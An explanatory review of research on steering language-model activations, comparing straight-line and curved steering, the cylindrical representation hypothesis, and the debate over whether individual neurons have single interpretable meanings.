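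The flat circle alone can't explain the jumping. If later layers scored each day by a dot product with its position on the circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would score 0.20 for Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. The jump suggests that each day also has a direction of its own. The midpoint would keep half of Monday's direction and half of Thursday's, but none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's.

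The curve has a narrower advantage than the ratio suggests. Both paths end at the average activation for the target day, so a developer who wants the model to answer "Thursday" can follow the straight path to its end. The curve matters when steering stops partway. For weekdays, even the straight path scored under 0.02 per step, probably because the output changes suddenly, so at most steps it is close to the normal output for one of the two days. The score also counts any departure from the curve as unnatural. An even split between Monday and Thursday would score about 0.35 against a point that gives Monday all the probability, yet it would be the right output for a question where either day could be correct.

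The curved method also replaced only the 64 chosen components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight method replaced everything. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from what the straight method erased rather than from shape. A fairer test would have replaced the same components in both methods. Both methods also overwrite activation values, whereas steering usually adds a vector to them.

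### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked a path along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it, without including the activation curve in the objective. If the model's outputs left the activations largely undetermined, as one would expect from the non-identifiability argument, the search could have ended almost anywhere in activation space.

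The paths that the optimiser found usually ended up near the curve. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the paths for weekdays, months and letters scored 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The result for ages was less convincing, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the curve than the path scores are, because the search started from outputs. But the optimiser could search only 32 of the directions in which normal activations vary. The measure also doesn't count movement outside the directions that the curve occupies, so a path could move far from the curve in other directions and still score well.

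A curve through activations can come from the prompt rather than from training. In another task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid, and gave the model a walk of 2,048 words in which each word was a neighbour of the last. Park and colleagues had already shown that the model's activations come to reflect the grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved sheet to the activations and steered along it. Moving along one coordinate changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, while steering along a straight line again made the probability jump. The words have these positions only in that prompt, so a steering vector extracted from it would be useless in a prompt that arranged them differently.

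The last test used a small video model that predicts the next frame of a game in which a car builds up speed to climb out of a valley. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced a car that was blurred or in an ambiguous place, followed by a jump. Steering along the curved path made the car drive smoothly up the hill. The reported correlation of 0.99 between activation and output distances is weaker evidence here than in the language tasks because the researchers computed the "output" from the same activations, but that choice doesn't affect the blurred frames.

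Wurgaft and colleagues sum up their approach as a choice of how to measure distance. With the days of the week spaced evenly around a unit circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 1.95 long by ordinary distance, and the arc is 2.69. If distance through regions where activations seldom fall counts double, the straight line's length rises to about 3.9 and the arc becomes the shortest path. Linear steering corresponds to weighting every region equally.

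Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the known problems with steering, such as incoherent text and side effects, come from using straight lines in a curved space, but their experiments on days, months, letters and ages don't establish that. All four have a known order, which the method needs to fit a curve, and in each the next token shows directly where on the curve the model is. They acknowledge that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion remain to be tested, and that it's unclear whether a curve is the right way to represent such concepts.

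### Where steering follows a simple law

Some concepts seem not to need a curved representation. Wurgaft and colleagues summarize *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow et al., 2025) as showing that when a concept lies along a direction, steering raises its log-probability linearly.

Their account treats the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am playing this persona". Examples in the prompt supply evidence for the concept, while steering changes how probable it was before any evidence arrived. Bayes' rule adds the two together in log-odds:

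log-odds = b + aα + g(N)

Here b is the starting value, α is the steering strength, a is how strongly the model responds to steering, and g(N) is the evidence from N examples.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the log-odds of a behaviour start at b = −4, each example in the prompt adds 0.5, and each unit of steering strength adds a = 2. Four examples bring the log-odds to −2, a probability of 12%. Adding steering at strength 1 brings them to 0, or 50%, which would take eight examples without steering. Strength 2 brings them to 2, or 88%. With no examples, steering at strength 1 raises the probability only from 2% to 12%. So a vector can look weak on one prompt and strong on another even if the model represents the concept the same way in both. Behaviour can also change abruptly while the log-odds rise at a steady rate, so a bend in a graph of behaviour against steering strength is not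 evidence of a curved representation.

Ignoring normalisation, a linear law at the last layer follows from the algebra of the unembedding. At a middle layer, the law is an empirical finding and can't hold at every steering strength. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, preference rose almost linearly with steering strength at first, then flattened out.

### A cylinder around each input

Steering could fail on some inputs even if every concept were a perfectly straight direction. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute these failures to overlap between concepts. They drop the assumption that independent concepts can be perpendicular under a suitable inner product. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may well represent more concepts than that.

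For a given input, the ideal shift runs from the model's activation to the activation for a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. Gao and colleagues call the direction of this shift the axis. A steering vector averaged over other inputs will point partly along the axis and partly sideways. Under a single-direction account, how well the vector works depends on its angle to the axis. Under the cylindrical hypothesis, the sideways part can also help or harm, depending on its direction.

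For example, suppose the axis is (1, 0, 0) and the target concept's own direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) have the same length and the same cosine with the axis, 0.89. But their dot products with the concept's direction are 2.2 and 1.0, so the first pushes the concept more than twice as hard. Gao and colleagues reduce the sideways directions to a plane around the axis. They call the part of the plane where steering succeeds early the "sensitive sector". The hypothesis is named after the axis and the plane around it.

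The hypothesis predicts several kinds of trouble:

- A large sideways component should bring out the concept at a lower strength, but should also corrupt the text sooner.
- The angle θ between the steering vector and the axis should affect steerability through a product of the form sinᵐθ cosⁿθ.
- Two inputs with almost the same axis may respond quite differently to the same vector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same shift.

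The formula can't be right for small angles. It gives zero when θ is zero, so a vector pointing exactly along the ideal shift would have no effect, although Gao and colleagues elsewhere describe this alignment as the best case.

The researchers tested the predictions on 100 AxBench concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. A language model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, and its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of a sample of 102. As the researchers gradually shrank the sideways part of the vector, both the concept and corrupted text appeared later, as predicted. But this also shortened the vector. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the axis would lose 70% of its length if the sideways part were removed, and a weaker push in any direction should delay both effects. Rescaling the vectors to equal length would have shown whether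 the delay came from the change in direction or the change in length.

To test the third prediction, they took pairs of inputs and compared the similarity of their axes with the difference in the strengths at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, which isn't distinguishable from zero. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit if the axis carried little information, or if the measure of when the concept appears were noisy.

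Experiments on individual inputs give more direct evidence. Gao and colleagues trained steering vectors of 20 different lengths for the same input, took their main direction as the axis and the next two as the plane, and tried 30 directions around the axis. In the example they show in detail, some directions steadily lowered the loss for the desired answer and others raised it, and these good and bad sectors stayed in much the same places as steering grew stronger. The pattern changed when they kept the input but switched the target from C++ syntax to HTML attributes. In another case, strong enough steering produced the concept in every direction, so the sectors matter most at moderate strengths.

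Gao and colleagues also prove that the sensitive sector can't be worked out from the axis and the steering vector alone. They conclude that steering is partly unpredictable by nature, but the proof doesn't cover predictors that use more information. Gadgil and colleagues, for instance, chose a vector and a layer based on the prompt, and reduced the share of inputs that steering failed to help. Researchers first described refusal as a single direction, but it appears to involve several.

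### Neurons with one main job

The work on curves and cylinders starts from the space of activations. Another line of work returns to individual neurons, the numbers that an MLP block computes just before its last matrix. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders to try to undo this overlap.

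In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, 15 October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. The most famous neuron thought to mix unrelated concepts, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape. Other neurons seem to have expanded from one idea to related ones, like a language neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself".

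A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a pole. His main estimate is that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one function.

That second choice matters a lot. In 2023 his own project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 neurons sampled from the same model. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools or a more generous standard. Mowshowitz likewise notes that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

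In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report measurements that rely less on judging what a neuron means. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised "expert" blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

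Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still seem to have mixed meanings. He also worries about completeness, since a neuron that is harmless alone could contribute to a harmful computation with others.

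*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous author that has had little scrutiny, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token when their loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. If the result holds up, each neuron in a large model may be easy to interpret, but the explanation of any one token may get longer as models grow.

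### What this means for directions

Readable neurons wouldn't make directions obsolete, because a neuron also writes a direction. When neuron i has the value mᵢ, it adds

mᵢ wᵢ

to the residual stream, where wᵢ is a fixed vector from the MLP's last matrix. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call this a context-gated steering vector. The direction never changes, and the context sets the amount. Prompt Steering Replacement has the same form, so its edit at each layer amounts to adding one extra neuron.

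Neurons do have an advantage as units of analysis. The residual stream has no preferred axes, and different steering vectors may have the same effect. But the MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons would generally change what the model computes. Each neuron therefore has its own output vector, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream, and researchers can find this vector without choosing an inner product.

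Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, tested these vectors on open models. They chose neurons by what activates each one and what it adds to the output, without training anything. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is activated by unrelated prompts, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about who wrote a Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

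Even if every neuron had only one meaning, the neurons' output vectors would still overlap. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but each of its activations has only 1,600 numbers, so these vectors can't all be perpendicular. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* draws the same distinction between neurons with several meanings and concepts that share a space. Steering along one neuron's vector can therefore affect others. A behaviour such as sycophancy may also depend on many neurons at once, in which case their combined effect is one or more directions that don't belong to any single neuron.

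### How far a straight line can go

On a circle of radius 1, a straight line across an angle θ (in radians) strays from the arc by at most

1 − cos(θ/2) ≈ θ²/8

when θ is small. Between neighbouring days the gap is 0.10, between Monday and Wednesday it's 0.38, and between Monday and Thursday it's 0.78. Halving a short step cuts the error to about a quarter, so almost any smooth curve looks straight to a small enough steering vector. This gives another reason to prefer low strengths, besides the damage that large vectors do to the text.

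A straight line is also enough when only two states of a concept matter, because it can miss the states in between without harm. Many alignment tasks may be like this. A developer who wants a model to admit its mistakes, for example, doesn't need it to pass through intermediate degrees of honesty. A fixed vector works poorly when the right direction depends on where the activation starts, as with "one day later", or when the context creates the representation, as with the grid of words.

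Near any point on a curve, a small step along the tangent is ordinary vector addition. The tangent turns as the activation moves, so steering along the curve takes more than one direction. The developer controls the position along the curve, and the shift needed to change that position depends on the input. In the terms used for fine-tuning, curved steering is an input-dependent shift whose shape is known.

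The circle of days fits some versions of the linear representation hypothesis but not others. It lies in a plane, so two linear probes, one for each axis, can recover the day exactly. But the step from Monday to Tuesday isn't parallel to the step from Thursday to Friday, so the version based on parallel differences fails. The circle is consistent with the claim that models represent each concept in a small set of directions, but not with the claim that each concept has one direction.

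Nobody has yet shown that a behaviour is hard to steer because its representation is curved. Braun suspected that curvature was the cause, but the cylindrical hypothesis explains similar failures with straight directions. One could test the two explanations on Tan and colleagues' datasets by finding the best shift for each input separately. A curve would explain the failures if inputs with similar activations need similar shifts, and the shifts change gradually from one region to the next. It would not explain them if inputs with nearly identical activations need very different shifts.
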